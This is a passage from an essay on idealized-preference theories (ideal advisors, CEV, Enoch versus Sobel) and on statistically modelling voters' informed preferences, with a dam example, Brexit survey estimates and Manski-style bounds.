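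*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The modeler would simulate many versions of the person, starting at different times and developing in different ways, and some would vote and trade with one another. Nobody would need amnesia, since each member would live only one life. But no member would have the experience to compare all the lives. Someone also has to appoint the members. If the modeler seats six villagers who studied with the engineers and four who lived with the families, and they vote as those simulations did, the parliament will approve the dam.

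### Why idealize at all?

*Why Idealize?* (David Enoch, 2005) raised a more basic objection, to which Sobel's 2009 article replies. Enoch compares idealizing a person to maintaining a watch. We charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and we would have no reason to maintain the watch.

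Full-information theories seem to be in this second position. Their defenders usually hold that a person's informed desires *make* things good for that person, so nothing is good for the person independently of those desires. Enoch asks why, in that case, these philosophers don't use people's actual desires. If their only reason is that actual desires sometimes lead to absurd results, they seem to be adjusting the theory to produce answers they already believed.

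Sobel answers that proper reflection requires an accurate picture of what the options are like. If the villager wants the dam because he imagines a clear lake, and the reservoir will be a mudflat for half the year, then in a sense he doesn't want this dam. An accurate picture lets him respond to the actual dam, and the modeler can provide it without any opinion about whether he ought to want the dam. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can clean the person's palate between samples and vary the order without knowing which flavor the person will prefer.

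Enoch wasn't persuaded, and he replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's argument seems to justify correcting the villager's picture of the reservoir. It gives the modeler less justification for educating the villager further. Tasters vary the order of the samples so that order doesn't bias the result, and their tastes stay the same throughout the test. A year with the engineers might change the villager's tastes as well as his information. In that case, the villager before and after that year would disagree about the dam even with an accurate picture of it available to both.

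In a talk on the same debate, Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be. At least two of these roles are easy to confuse in the villager's case. Telling him about the mudflat corrects a mistake about how to get what he already wants. Deciding how much the river should matter to him compared with electricity goes further, because his present wishes may not determine that. The first role is fairly easy to defend, and people may accept the second because it looks like the first.

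### More facts, and in what order

A modeler could try to justify her choice by finding a way of reflecting that is best for everyone, whatever they think of it. Full information is the most promising candidate. It removes factual mistakes, and someone who knows everything has no reason to wait before deciding. Any remaining decision is theirs to make, because no further fact could show that they were wrong.

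Suppose a novel turns nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist, though it contains no false statements or faulty arguments. A woman who has spent her life helping others learns that it would do the same to her. She regards it as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would say that it had opened her eyes. Does her idealized self read the book?

If full information includes knowing what it is like to read every book, then proper reflection includes reading a persuasive novel. The modeler might prefer to exclude the novel, but she can't give the usual reason, that it misleads people about the facts. She could instead ask whether it would persuade people whatever it said. A hypnotist who could convince people of anything isn't helping them reflect, because what he says makes no difference. The novel works only because of what it says, so this test wouldn't exclude it. But the test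 would cast doubt on some attachments that most of us think are fine. For example, people tend to love the town they grew up in, and would have loved another one if they had grown up there.

Full information may also fail to settle the outcome, because the order in which someone learns the same things can matter. Let *r* be the weight the villager gives to the river, between 0 and 1, with the rest going to electricity. Suppose he starts with *r* at 0.5 and opposes the dam when *r* is above 0.5. Each lesson from the engineers cuts *r* in half, and each lesson from the families moves it halfway toward 1. If he hears the engineers and then the families, *r* goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625, and he opposes the dam. If he hears the families first, *r* goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375, and he supports it.

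Repeating the lessons doesn't settle his view. If they keep alternating, *r* ends up swinging between one third and two thirds, and he changes his mind after each lesson. The modeler could take the average, 0.5, which leaves him exactly undecided. She could also object that he is too easily swayed by whoever spoke last, and correct for that. But in real life the early lessons often have the greatest effect, because they influence which friends people make and which books they read next. If the villager took a job with the engineers after his first lesson, he might never listen to the families in the same way. To call either pattern a bias, the modeler needs some idea of how much influence each lesson should have had.

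The same difficulty comes up with most other suggested improvements. Philosophers often recommend *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. But someone has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong feeling about one case. Scientists can justify preferring simple theories by pointing to how well they have predicted things. It isn't obvious why that preference should carry over to values if there is no independent truth about them to predict. A modeler who adds empathy, calm or a vivid imagination to the idealization may have good reasons, but those reasons will be partly moral, and a person who didn't share them could object.

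The villager could also absorb only so much information and still be recognizable. A mind that knew everything relevant to a dam, including what every affected person and animal would feel, would be nothing like his. If it recommended something he couldn't understand, he might reasonably wonder whether it was still speaking for him. We wouldn't decide how to treat a dog by asking what it would want with a vastly enlarged brain, and it is hard to say exactly why the same exercise should have more authority for a human. Norlin's alternative limits the villager to what he could take in, which makes the result much more recognizable. It also makes the choice of lessons more important, since he can't have all of them.

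### Letting people choose how they reflect

The modeler could let the villager decide what counts as proper reflection. He may already have views about whom to trust and how to make up his mind, and CEV partly relies on such views when it refers to the people "we wished we were". If he wants to reflect by talking to his neighbors for a month, she can simulate that without imposing a foreign idea of reasoning on him.

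People can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about dams. The villager may want to think calmly, but he may also distrust people who are calm about losing their homes. Asking him to resolve this in the way he thinks best doesn't help, because he is conflicted about which way is best. His answer may also depend on his mood or on what he read last, in which case the modeler has to decide which answer represents him.

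It is also unclear why his views about reflection should overrule everything else he cares about. Suppose he says that he always wants his values to be consistent, and making them consistent would mean giving up his attachment to the river. He might give it up, or he might equally decide that consistency is less important than he thought. People do revise their ideas about good reasoning when they see what those ideas imply. A modeler who fixes the procedure in advance to match his stated preference rules out such a revision, because she treats his opinion about reflection as infallible and all his other opinions as open to correction.

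Some people would also choose a bad way to reflect. A member of a strict sect might say that proper reflection means reading only the sect's books. If the modeler accepts this, the idealized person may never learn facts that would have changed their mind. If she includes those facts anyway, she is no longer relying on the person's own idea of proper reflection.

All of this applies to well-informed people too, but the approach works worst for people who know little about the question. Suppose we ask a hydrologist and the villager how they would like to think about the dam. The hydrologist knows which studies exist, which ones the construction company paid for, and which kinds of evidence have changed her mind about dams before. She may still choose a poor way to reflect, but her choice draws on relevant experience. The villager may ask to hear from "an expert" without knowing that hydrologists,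 economists and ecologists would each tell him about different things. He can't ask to learn what happened to people displaced by earlier dams if he doesn't know that anyone has studied it. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer is even worse off, because he has heard of almost none of the subjects he would need to study.

The villager's views on reflection still have some value. He has probably learned from buying animals and settling quarrels to hear both sides and be careful with anyone who stands to gain. These rules don't depend on knowing about dams, and they exclude some ways of educating him, such as a year spent only with the company's engineers. He also knows things about himself that could matter, such as his tendency to agree with confident people and regret it later. A modeler can use his general views about reflection while giving less weight to his views on which lessons he needs. But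 she has to decide which views belong in which group, and he can't check whether she has done so fairly.

### Procedures that approve of themselves

Before the modeler could ask what the villager would think about reflection once he was better informed, she would have to choose a way to inform him, which is the circularity problem discussed earlier.

She might look for a way of reflecting that the villager would approve of after going through it, but in her simulations two ways pass this test, and each leads him to reject the other. The version of him who spent a year with the engineers says it was exactly what he needed, because he had been sentimental about the river and would have stayed that way if he had lived with the families. The version who spent a year with the families is just as grateful, and thinks the engineers would have taught him to ignore everything they couldn't measure.

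Passing is easy because people tend to approve of whatever gave them their present values. Readers of the novel value their own interests, so they are glad they read it. Someone who had been effectively brainwashed would probably recommend the process too. Regret can therefore count against an education more clearly than approval can count in its favor. If the villager said after his year with the engineers that they had bullied him into agreement, the modeler would have a good reason not to use that kind of education.

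Adding another check doesn't remove the problem. The modeler could have ten simulated villagers think about each step for a thousand years before allowing it, but someone could still ask why she stopped at ten, or why nobody checked their instructions. She has to stop somewhere, and for ordinary purposes this may not matter much, since people constantly rely on checks that could have been stricter. It matters more if the result is supposed to *be* the villager's true verdict rather than a decent guess at it, because then any unchecked step partly determines what that verdict is.

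There may be much less to worry about if nearly all sensible ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusion. Even when they don't, they may all lead people to see certain things as mistakes. Both educated villagers would object if the company built the dam so badly that it burst, and no plausible course of study would change that. But someone still has to decide which ways of reflecting are sensible, which means excluding the hypnotist and perhaps the novel.

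### Taking small steps

Another reply is that nobody has to design the whole process at the start. The modeler can begin with a small and obvious improvement, such as giving the villager a week without urgent work and a reliable map of the reservoir. The slightly better informed villager can then choose the next improvement, and so on. The villager must approve each change, and will usually be better placed to judge it than at the start. Similarly, humanity might first remove the most immediate dangers and the worst kinds of conflict, and leave the harder questions about reflection until it is better able to answer them.

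This seems much safer than going straight to an all-knowing advisor. It is especially useful for low-information people, because their views about reflection should get stronger as they learn. After a week, the villager may have learned that ecologists exist and ask to speak to one. If something goes wrong, the latest version of him is still close enough to the original to notice, and can explain the problem in words the original would understand.

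Small steps can add up, however. Suppose the villager starts with *r* at 0.3 and will accept any lesson that changes it by no more than 0.1. Five such lessons can raise it to 0.8, although he would have refused a single lesson that did so. Three can lower it to zero. At each point on either path he approves of the next step, so the modeler can't use his approval to choose between them. Similarly, the woman who would refuse to read the egoist novel might agree to read one page, and then be slightly more willing to read another.

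The modeler could guard against this by requiring the original villager to approve every step as well. That is close to Yudkowsky's rule about short distances, which gives the last word to a person who still disagrees after hearing the explanation. But the original villager would then block any lesson whose value he couldn't yet see, including some he badly needs. A less strict rule might let the process continue while he is only puzzled and stop it when he objects. The modeler would have to decide how much puzzlement to allow.

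People who favor small steps can accept that even the simplest of them involves a value judgment. A person isn't a single coherent agent, and a quiet week may strengthen the villager's patient side at the expense of his anger. He might be angry because the company has cheated people before, and calm may make him forget why that matters. The effect is easier to see in groups, where an early decision about who speaks first or who sets the agenda can change who has power later. The judgment involved in a quiet week is still far smaller and easier to challenge than the one involved in a complete theory of ideal reflection, so small steps leave the modeler with less to decide.

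The villager may also reach a point where he has all the information he can use and is still torn. More simulation would show the modeler what he would do next, but on one view, he would then be making up his mind rather than discovering a preference he already had. He could even learn what some idealized version of himself wanted and decide to ignore it. If this view is right, a modeler who correctly predicts his decision still hasn't given him the chance to make it. This matters most for people like Dan in the tariff example, who have no view to uncover.

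### Speaking for people as they might have been

Political thinkers argued about this long before anyone proposed simulating voters. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács distinguished what workers actually thought from their "imputed" consciousness, the thoughts and feelings they would have if they fully grasped their situation and the interests that followed from it. He insisted that this imputed consciousness was neither the sum nor the average of what individual workers believed, and he regarded the Communist Party as its bearer.

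In Lukács's idealization, people understand their place in society as Marxists understand it. Workers can't show that the party has misread them by disagreeing with it, because their disagreement may only mean that they haven't yet reached the consciousness of their class. A modeler who works from each person's own answers is in a better position than the party, since different answers would lead her to different verdicts. She would lose this advantage if she treated every answer that conflicted with her idealization as a sign of ignorance.

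Isaiah Berlin attacked this way of speaking for people in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Berlin accepted that forcing people to do something whose value they can't see may sometimes benefit them. He objected to the further claim that they are not being forced, because their real or rational self has willed it. A government that makes this claim can ignore what people say they want while describing itself as obeying them.

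Read strictly, Berlin's objection seems to apply to every extrapolation, because the person hasn't made the extrapolated choice. But the objection is much stronger against some uses of the result than others. If an online tool tells a voter how she might vote if she knew more, she can think it over and ignore it. As long as the tool presents its answer as an estimate, nobody has impersonated her. Doctors who ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted also go beyond anything he has chosen that day, but they aren't contradicting him, and doing nothing would also be a decision.

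Fred's case is less straightforward, because giving him box B goes against his request for box A. Few people would call this oppression, since he wants the diamond and would change his request as soon as he heard where it was. The easiest way to respect him is to tell him, if there is time. If he still asks for box A, perhaps because he likes the box, giving him box B overrules him rather than correcting a mistake.

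The objection is strongest when somebody has stated a wish, has no chance to respond to the correction, and has to live with the result. Modelled democracy would put many voters in this position at once. If the villager tells the interviewer that he opposes the dam and the model counts him as a supporter, the government may have good reasons to build the dam, but it can't truthfully tell him that he chose it. Ahlstrom-Vij's defense, that the estimate is what the voter really wanted, is weak if the estimate depends on whether the villager would have listened to the engineers or the families first.

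If the villager has never expressed a view on dams, the modeler overrides nothing when she assigns him one, so the objection is much weaker. But he may have said nothing because nobody asked, and once the model has produced an answer for him, there may be no reason for anyone to ask. Citizens could also vote to adopt modelled democracy, and the government could then cite a real choice they had made. But when they voted, they would know about as little about statistical models as the villager knows about dams.

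## How are informed preferences estimated from survey data?

The statistical model behind modelled democracy is much simpler than the simulator in the dam example. Researchers need only one survey and don't have to follow anyone through a course of study. They compare the opinions of respondents who know more about politics with those of respondents who know less, and use the difference to estimate everyone's informed preference.

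Suppose a district of 1,000 voters is deciding whether to build a dam. Half of them live in town and half in villages along the river. Each voter takes a short test of political knowledge and gives an opinion on the dam.

| Group | Voters | Share who oppose the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Townspeople with full marks | 400 | 30% |
| Other townspeople | 100 | 20% |
| Villagers with full marks | 100 | 80% |
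| Other villagers | 400 | 50% |

The dam is opposed by 420 people, or 42%. Measuring informed opinion by counting only the 500 people with full marks gives 40% opposed (200 people), but four out of five of those 500 live in town. The simulation instead applies the percentage opposed among informed townspeople to all townspeople, and the percentage among informed villagers to all villagers. This gives an estimated 150 opponents in town and 400 in the villages, a 55% majority against the dam.

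Some pollsters have used a version of the first method. They word questions so that people who know little will say "don't know", and then leave those people out. Ahlstrom-Vij repeats the political scientist Scott Althaus's objection that the people left out come mostly from certain groups, so the result omits those groups' needs and values.

### From a test score to a total

Larry Bartels, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and Althaus all published simulations of this kind in the 1990s. Real surveys record many more traits than where someone lives, and a table with a row for every combination would soon have more rows than respondents. The researchers therefore use regression, which estimates how much each trait contributes to an opinion. For a question with two answers, a common form is

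log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* · *K*

where *p* is the probability that a person opposes the dam, *K* is their test score, and *b* is how much each correct answer matters. The term *a* adds up the contributions of everything else in the model, such as age, income and religion.

Suppose the estimate of *b* is 0.3, and a villager's traits give him an *a* of −0.8. He answered two of five questions correctly, so the right side is −0.2, which corresponds to a 45% chance of opposing the dam. The modeler changes his score to five and nothing else. The right side rises to 0.7, and his chance of opposing the dam rises to 67%. She does the same for everyone, averages the resulting chances, and subtracts the share who actually reported opposing it to get the information effect for the whole district.

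The villager's own opinion of the dam barely affects his estimate, because it only helps to determine *a* and *b*, along with everyone else's. Another villager with the same traits and score would also get 67%, even if one supports the dam and the other opposes it. The average may still be accurate, just as an insurer can predict the number of accidents without knowing who will have them. But Ahlstrom-Vij's argument that an informed preference belongs to the voter was about someone who corrects a particular mistake and regrets it. The model doesn't identify the villager's mistake or test whether he has made one.

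If the equation uses the same *b* for everybody, learning more shifts everyone's estimated preferences in the same direction. Bartels and Althaus let *b* vary with people's traits, so that learning could make one group favor a policy more and another favor it less.

### What the simulations found

In *Uninformed Votes*, a 1996 study of the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, Bartels found that voters' probabilities of choosing a candidate differed by an average of about ten percentage points from what they would have been with full information. Many of these differences canceled out, because some voters would have moved toward the Democrat and others toward the Republican. But incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats did almost two points better.

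Bartels later estimated, in *The Irrational Electorate*, that the actual popular vote differed from the informed one by an average of three points, enough to swing a close election. According to Ahlstrom-Vij's summary of the results, none of these elections was close enough for the gap to change the winner.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy opinions in the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992. The public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been equally well informed. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in Althaus's later book, *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), the average effect across all the survey questions was 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. On nearly half of the questions about governance,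 the correction changed what the public seemed to prefer. Informed Americans were less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on morality and the limits of government.

Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations in which better-informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections (André Blais and colleagues) and two of six Swedish elections (Henrik Oscarsson). These countries have more parties than the United States, so knowledge can move voters in several directions. In Kasper Hansen's model of one Danish election, the same coalition stayed in power, but doubling voters' knowledge almost doubled support for the Conservatives.

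These results make it less likely that the method just reflects the politics of whoever uses it. Bartels's informed voters lean slightly away from the Democrats, Oscarsson's lean toward the parties of the right, and Althaus's move left on some issues and right on others. The results also challenge a popular defense of uninformed voters, that they can vote as they would if they knew more by following a party or a trusted endorsement. If that were true, raising everyone's knowledge score should change very little.

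In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon defends the uninformed voter with different evidence. He compared Americans who became better informed with similar Americans who didn't, and found no difference in their votes on election day. He also doubts that anyone can estimate what would happen if everyone were well informed, because candidates, journalists and advertisers would all behave differently. The simulations hold candidates and parties fixed, so they estimate how an informed public would have chosen among options designed for an uninformed one. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts this limitation, and expects that parties would change their positions over time if they had to appeal to modeled preferences.

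### One referendum, five estimates

In June 2016 the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, by 51.9% to 48.1%. A year later the British Election Study, an academic survey, interviewed 2,194 people face to face and asked how they had voted. Ahlstrom-Vij used these interviews to illustrate modelled democracy. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023) used them again in *As We Like It* to ask whether the referendum had revealed the will of the people. Because both papers start from the same interviews, comparing them shows how much the modeler's choices can matter.

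The survey tested knowledge by asking people whether six statements were true or false: polling stations close at 10 pm on election day; nobody may stand for parliament without paying a deposit; only taxpayers may vote in a general election; the Liberal Democrats favor proportional representation; members of parliament from different parties sit on committees together; and there are about 100 members of parliament.

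None of these six statements is about the European Union. A fish exporter who knows European customs rules in detail might get the one about deposits wrong, and someone who follows Westminster politics closely might get all six right while believing false things about European trade. The political scientist Arthur Lupia has objected that the academics who write such tests assume the facts matter to everyone because they matter to them.

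Ahlstrom-Vij (2024), in *Political Knowledge*, replies that Lupia confuses testing people with teaching them. Nobody needs to know how many members parliament has to vote well, but people who follow politics usually do know, so knowing it is a useful sign of what else someone knows. People well informed about one area of politics tend to be well informed about others, and tests with as few as five questions perform about as well as long ones.

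This is a good defense of the test as a way to find informed people. It also means that when the modeler raises a voter's score, she is estimating what he would think if he had everything that usually goes with knowing how many members of parliament there are, not just that one fact. That probably includes some knowledge of the European Union, and it may also include traits other than knowledge.

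The villager could object that the test leaves out things he knows and the experts don't, such as what a flood does to a field. Ahlstrom-Vij answers a similar worry by saying that the model keeps people's income, race and other circumstances the same, so it also keeps the knowledge that comes from living in them. That may be roughly right for poverty or racism, which many respondents have experienced. It is less convincing for the villager, unless the survey records who lives by a river.

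The modeler also chooses what counts as fully informed. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge described people's interests as what they would prefer if they could live out the consequences of each choice before making it. No respondent has done that, so surveys contain no data on people who meet this standard. Full marks on a short test is a far lower standard, but some people reach it. In the 2023 paper, 26% of respondents did, and the model treated everyone else as uninformed, whether they had missed one statement or all six. The first paper dropped two statements as too easy and used a continuous score based on the other four. Bartels relied on interviewers' impressions instead, so his fully informed voters are those an interviewer would have given the top rating.

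How researchers handle missing answers can change the results. In the 2017 survey, 902 respondents reported voting Remain and 893 Leave, which put Remain at 50.3%. Ahlstrom-Vij then excluded respondents who had left out any answer his models needed, which removed 328 voters and lowered Remain's share to 49.4%. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen instead filled in missing answers with statistical guesses and weighted the respondents to resemble the population.

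The two papers together produced five main estimates of informed support for Remain.

| Model | Respondents | Starting figure for Remain | Informed Remain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij, main model | 1,467 | 49.4% (sample) | 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| The same, without party identity and union membership | 1,467 | 49.4% (sample) | 55.7% | 6.3 points |
| Main model, with authoritarianism added | 1,467 | 49.4% (sample) | 51.9% | 2.5 points |
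| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, with partisanship | 2,067 | 48.1% (official result) | 57.8% | 9.7 points |
| The same, without partisanship | 2,067 | 48.1% (official result) | 58.7% | 10.6 points |

Remain wins in all five estimates, with a share about 2 to 9 points above half. This is some evidence that its lead doesn't depend on one particular choice. But the estimates come from the same interviews, so if the informed people interviewed happened to be unusually pro-European, all five would overstate support for Remain. The lowest figure is also too close to half to be a secure majority. An ordinary poll of 1,467 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and an estimate that also depends on a regression is unlikely to be more precise.

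The last column isn't comparable between the papers. Ahlstrom-Vij measured the effect of information from what his sample reported. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen measured it from the official result, so their figures also include any difference between the sample and the country. Before weighting, Remain's share among respondents who reported a vote was about two points above its official share. Weighting may have removed some of that gap, but any gap left would count as an effect of information.

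Even the two models that include party identity differ by about three points in their estimates of informed support, and no single choice obviously explains the gap. The papers differ in how many test statements they used, how they scored them, which background traits they used and how they treated missing answers. The 2023 models also included people who hadn't voted, but that probably isn't the reason. When Ahlstrom-Vij included nonvoters in his first paper, his estimate moved only from 54.5% to 55%.

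The 2023 models also gave extra weight to people whose knowledge was unusual for their gender, age, income and education. This makes the informed and uninformed groups more alike on these traits, but it can make a few people very influential. One respondent would have had a weight of 120, compared with an average of 2, so Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen reduced it to 48.

Both papers estimated a single effect of knowledge for everyone. In the 2023 model with partisanship, full marks multiply the odds of choosing Remain over Leave by about 1.76. This raises a voter's chance of choosing Remain from 50% to 64%, or from 20% to 31%, and moves nobody toward Leave. If learning about politics would have made some voters, such as left-wing trade unionists, more hostile to the European Union, these models couldn't show it. Althaus's average effect was about twice as large for individuals as for the public as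 a whole, which suggests that people often move in opposite directions.

Ahlstrom-Vij's 2024 paper used a different sample, a 2019 survey with 30,842 respondents, and found an effect of 4.3 points toward Remain. When he removed 431 people whose answers the model had predicted especially badly and estimated the model again, the effect rose to 6.5 points, with informed support for Remain at 58.6%. It is reassuring that a much larger survey gave an effect in the same direction. But removing so few people increased the effect by about half, and those people may have voted sincerely for reasons that the model didn't capture.

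### Which parts of a person stay the same

A modeler has to hold some of a voter's traits fixed. Otherwise the model would estimate only an average effect of information for the whole country, from which we could learn little about what any particular voter would want. But she can't hold all of the voter's opinions fixed, because then learning couldn't change anything. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests including traits that help to explain people's opinions and leaving out traits that would wrongly stop information from having an effect.

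Party identity is a difficult case because learning about politics might change it. A man who has always thought of himself as a Conservative might learn more about where the parties stand, decide that he was really a Liberal Democrat, and vote Remain. A model that holds party identity fixed compares him with informed people who are still Conservatives, and so assumes that he would remain a Conservative if he learned more. A model without party identity compares him with informed people of similar age, income and religion, whichever party they now support.

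Ahlstrom-Vij's first paper includes party identity in the main model because it is central to a voter's political self. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen prefer to leave it out because they think political knowledge affects which party people support and, through that, how they vote. Party identity would then be a *mediator*, and holding it fixed would hide part of the effect of learning.

Both positions make sense, for different purposes. Someone who wants to estimate the full effect of learning on the man's vote should let his party change. Someone who wants the estimate to represent him as a Conservative has a reason to keep it fixed. As with the perfect simulator, an experiment could show whether learning would make him leave the party, but not which version of him the estimate should represent.

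For the referendum, this choice changes the result by only about a point. Controlling for authoritarian attitudes matters more. Ahlstrom-Vij measured them by asking whether young people lack respect for traditional British values, whether some crimes deserve the death penalty and whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences. When he held these attitudes fixed, the effect of information fell from 5.1 points to 2.5.

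There are at least two explanations for that. Learning about politics may make people less authoritarian, in which case holding the attitudes fixed hides a real effect. Or people who are less authoritarian for other reasons may be more likely both to learn about politics and to vote Remain. In that case, leaving the attitudes out of the model attributes to information a difference it didn't cause. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single survey, because in both cases informed people would be less authoritarian and more likely to support Remain. Both could also be partly true.

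Ahlstrom-Vij favors the first explanation. He accepts that a tendency toward authoritarianism is probably innate, but argues that it may stay dormant, depending partly on how well informed someone becomes early in their political development. This seems plausible, but it changes what "informed voter" means. A sixty-year-old woman who reads about politics for a year may keep attitudes she wouldn't have developed if she had grown up in a well-informed household. If the model leaves authoritarianism out for Ahlstrom-Vij's reason, its estimate is closer to what she would want after growing up better informed than after a year of reading.

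The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk took much more as given: each voter's party, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance. They asked whether voters had chosen the candidate who best matched these, and found that about 70% had. Bartels points out that those positions and opinions may themselves contain errors. A voter who opposes a policy only because she misunderstands it would count as voting correctly if she chose a candidate who also opposes it.

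Holding more traits fixed also leaves fewer people to learn from. Ahlstrom-Vij's main model has to estimate 67 numbers, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten respondents for each, or 670 in total. He wouldn't try to model an election with fewer than 1,000 voters. There might therefore be too few villagers by the river to model separately, and the modeler would have to use data from people elsewhere who resembled them in the traits she had measured.

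### Averaging several models

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes that when people disagree about the right model, the authorities could run a range of reasonable ones and let the average decide the result. His own three models average 54.0% for Remain. That way, no single disputed modelling choice decides the election, and everyone can see how much the choices matter. If all the models produce the same winner, there may be no need to argue about which is best.

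Averaging works well when the models are different attempts to measure the same thing. Suppose one statistician fills in missing answers and another leaves out incomplete interviews. Both are estimating the same informed vote, and neither method is obviously better, so an average is a sensible compromise. The dispute about whether learning reduces authoritarianism is partly of this kind. There is a fact about what learning does, and a modeler who is unsure of it could weight each model by how likely she thinks it is to be right. An equal average would treat the two explanations as equally likely, even if later evidence strongly favored one.

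Averaging works less well when the models answer different questions. One model might estimate what the Conservative would want if he learned more and stayed in his party, and another what he would want if he could leave it. If the answers are 45% and 55% for Remain, their average of 50% doesn't describe either version of him. People might still accept it as a fair compromise between two views of whom the vote should represent. But the reason to use the average would then be that they agreed to it, since it wouldn't be a better measurement of what he wants.

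Someone also has to decide which models are reasonable, and similar models can dominate the average. If Ahlstrom-Vij added a second authoritarianism model that also gave 51.9%, his average would fall to 53.5%. If he instead added the two models from the 2023 paper to the original three, it would rise to 55.7%. Remain wins either way, but in a closer contest the choice of models could decide the winner. If two models had Remain at 51% and 52% and a third had it at 45%, the average would be 49.3%, so Leave would win even though two of the three models had Remain ahead.

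Publishing the list before anyone votes would help prevent the "conceptual gerrymandering" mentioned earlier. A designer could still guess from earlier surveys that including authoritarianism would help Leave, so people from different parties should probably agree on the list.

Researchers might agree on models that all make the same mistake. Ahlstrom-Vij's three models use the same interviews and the same four test statements, and none allows for the possibility that learning pushes some people toward Leave. All three also assume that uninformed people would come to think like informed people who share their measured traits. If that assumption makes every estimate three points too favorable to Remain, the average of the estimates will be off by the same amount.

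## Can informed people stand in for uninformed ones?

In the dam survey, 80% of the villagers with full marks opposed the dam. The simulation therefore used 80% as the share of the other 400 villagers who would oppose it if they knew as much. But suppose most of the informed villagers started following politics because they already hated the dam, and learned enough from protest meetings and council minutes to get full marks. The other villagers stayed at home because the dam didn't bother them much. If only 55% of them would oppose it after learning the same things, opposition across the district would be 45%, rather than the 55% majority in the simulation. The survey answers would be the same whether the correct figure for these villagers was 80% or 55%.

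The simulation avoids this mistake only under *unconfoundedness*, the assumption that informed and uninformed people with the same measured traits differ in nothing else that affects their views. To state it exactly, imagine two answers for every person. *Y*₁ is the answer they would give if fully informed and *Y*₀ is the answer they would give if not, with 1 for opposing the dam and 0 for supporting it. Let *K* be 1 for people who are fully informed and 0 for everyone else, and let *X* stand for all the traits the survey measured. Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same *X*, *K* is statistically independent of *Y*₁ and *Y*₀. To estimate informed opinion, the modeler needs only the part about *Y*₁:

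P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *K* = 0, *X*) = P(*Y*₁ = 1 | *K* = 1, *X*)

The right side is the share of informed villagers of a given age, income and so on who oppose the dam, and a survey can measure it. The left side is the share of similar but uninformed villagers who would oppose it if they were informed. Nobody is informed and uninformed at the same time, so no survey can compare the two sides. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, calls this the problem of the missing counterfactual. A larger sample would measure the right side more precisely but still wouldn't measure the left. The modeler could survey the villagers again after some had learned more, but their new answers would also reflect whatever else had happened to them in the meantime.

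Researchers can check part of the assumption. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen confirmed that their weighting had made the informed and uninformed groups similar in gender, age, income and education. That doesn't show whether the groups still differed in curiosity or in how many friends they had in France.

The method also needs *overlap*, which means that the survey must include some informed people of every kind. The respondent with a weight of 120 is a warning sign. Such weights are normally 1 divided by the chance that someone with the respondent's traits would be as informed, or as uninformed, as they are. A weight of 120 implies a chance below 1%, so the model had hardly anyone else like that respondent to rely on.

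### What the data show without the assumption

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, worked out what researchers can still conclude without such assumptions. They fill in the missing answers with the lowest possible values, then with the highest, and report the range between the two results.

In the 2023 referendum study, 26% of the sample counted as fully informed. Suppose 60% of them backed Remain (an illustrative figure) and that everyone chooses either Remain or Leave. The other 74% might all choose Leave once informed, or all choose Remain:

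lowest: 0.26 · 0.60 + 0.74 · 0 = 0.156

highest: 0.26 · 0.60 + 0.74 · 1 = 0.896

Support for Remain in a fully informed public could therefore lie anywhere from 15.6% to 89.6%. These bounds are *sharp*, which, as Yasenov explains, means that every value between them is consistent with the data and the assumptions. At the lower end, every uninformed Remain voter would switch to Leave after learning more. That is consistent with every answer in the survey, though hardly anyone would believe it.

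The range is always as wide as the uninformed share of the public. If 26% are informed, the range can't show which side would win even when every informed person agrees, because the other 74% could outvote them. The modeler could narrow the range by lowering the pass mark. If 60% of people passed an easier test, the range would be 40 points wide, but it would describe a public that knew only enough to pass that test.

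She could also add a mild assumption about how people respond to learning. If nobody who voted Remain would abandon it on learning more, informed support can't be lower than the official 48.1%, so the range is 48.1% to 89.6%. If instead at most one in ten uninformed voters would change sides, the range is roughly 40.7% to 55.5%. The study's higher estimate of 58.7% is outside this second range because it requires a net shift to Remain of about one in seven uninformed voters.

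Each assumption makes the answer more useful but gives critics something else to reject. In *econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski uses the term "Law of Decreasing Credibility" for the principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. He complains that researchers often make assumptions too strong to defend so they can report a single number. Almost everyone can accept a range as wide as 15.6% to 89.6%, but nobody can use it to settle a referendum.

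### How wrong would the model have to be?

A modeler can look for a middle ground by keeping the model's estimate and asking how large an error would overturn it. Suppose uninformed voters, once informed, would be *d* percentage points less favorable to Remain than the model predicts. They make up 74% of the public, so informed support for Remain would be

58.7 − 0.74 · *d*

If *d* is 5, Remain still has 55%. It keeps its majority until *d* reaches about 12, because 8.7 divided by 0.74 is 11.8. For *d* to be that large, the model would have to wrongly assign about one in eight uninformed voters to Remain, net of errors in the other direction. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen regard an information effect above about three points as substantial, and theirs would stay above three until *d* was about 10.

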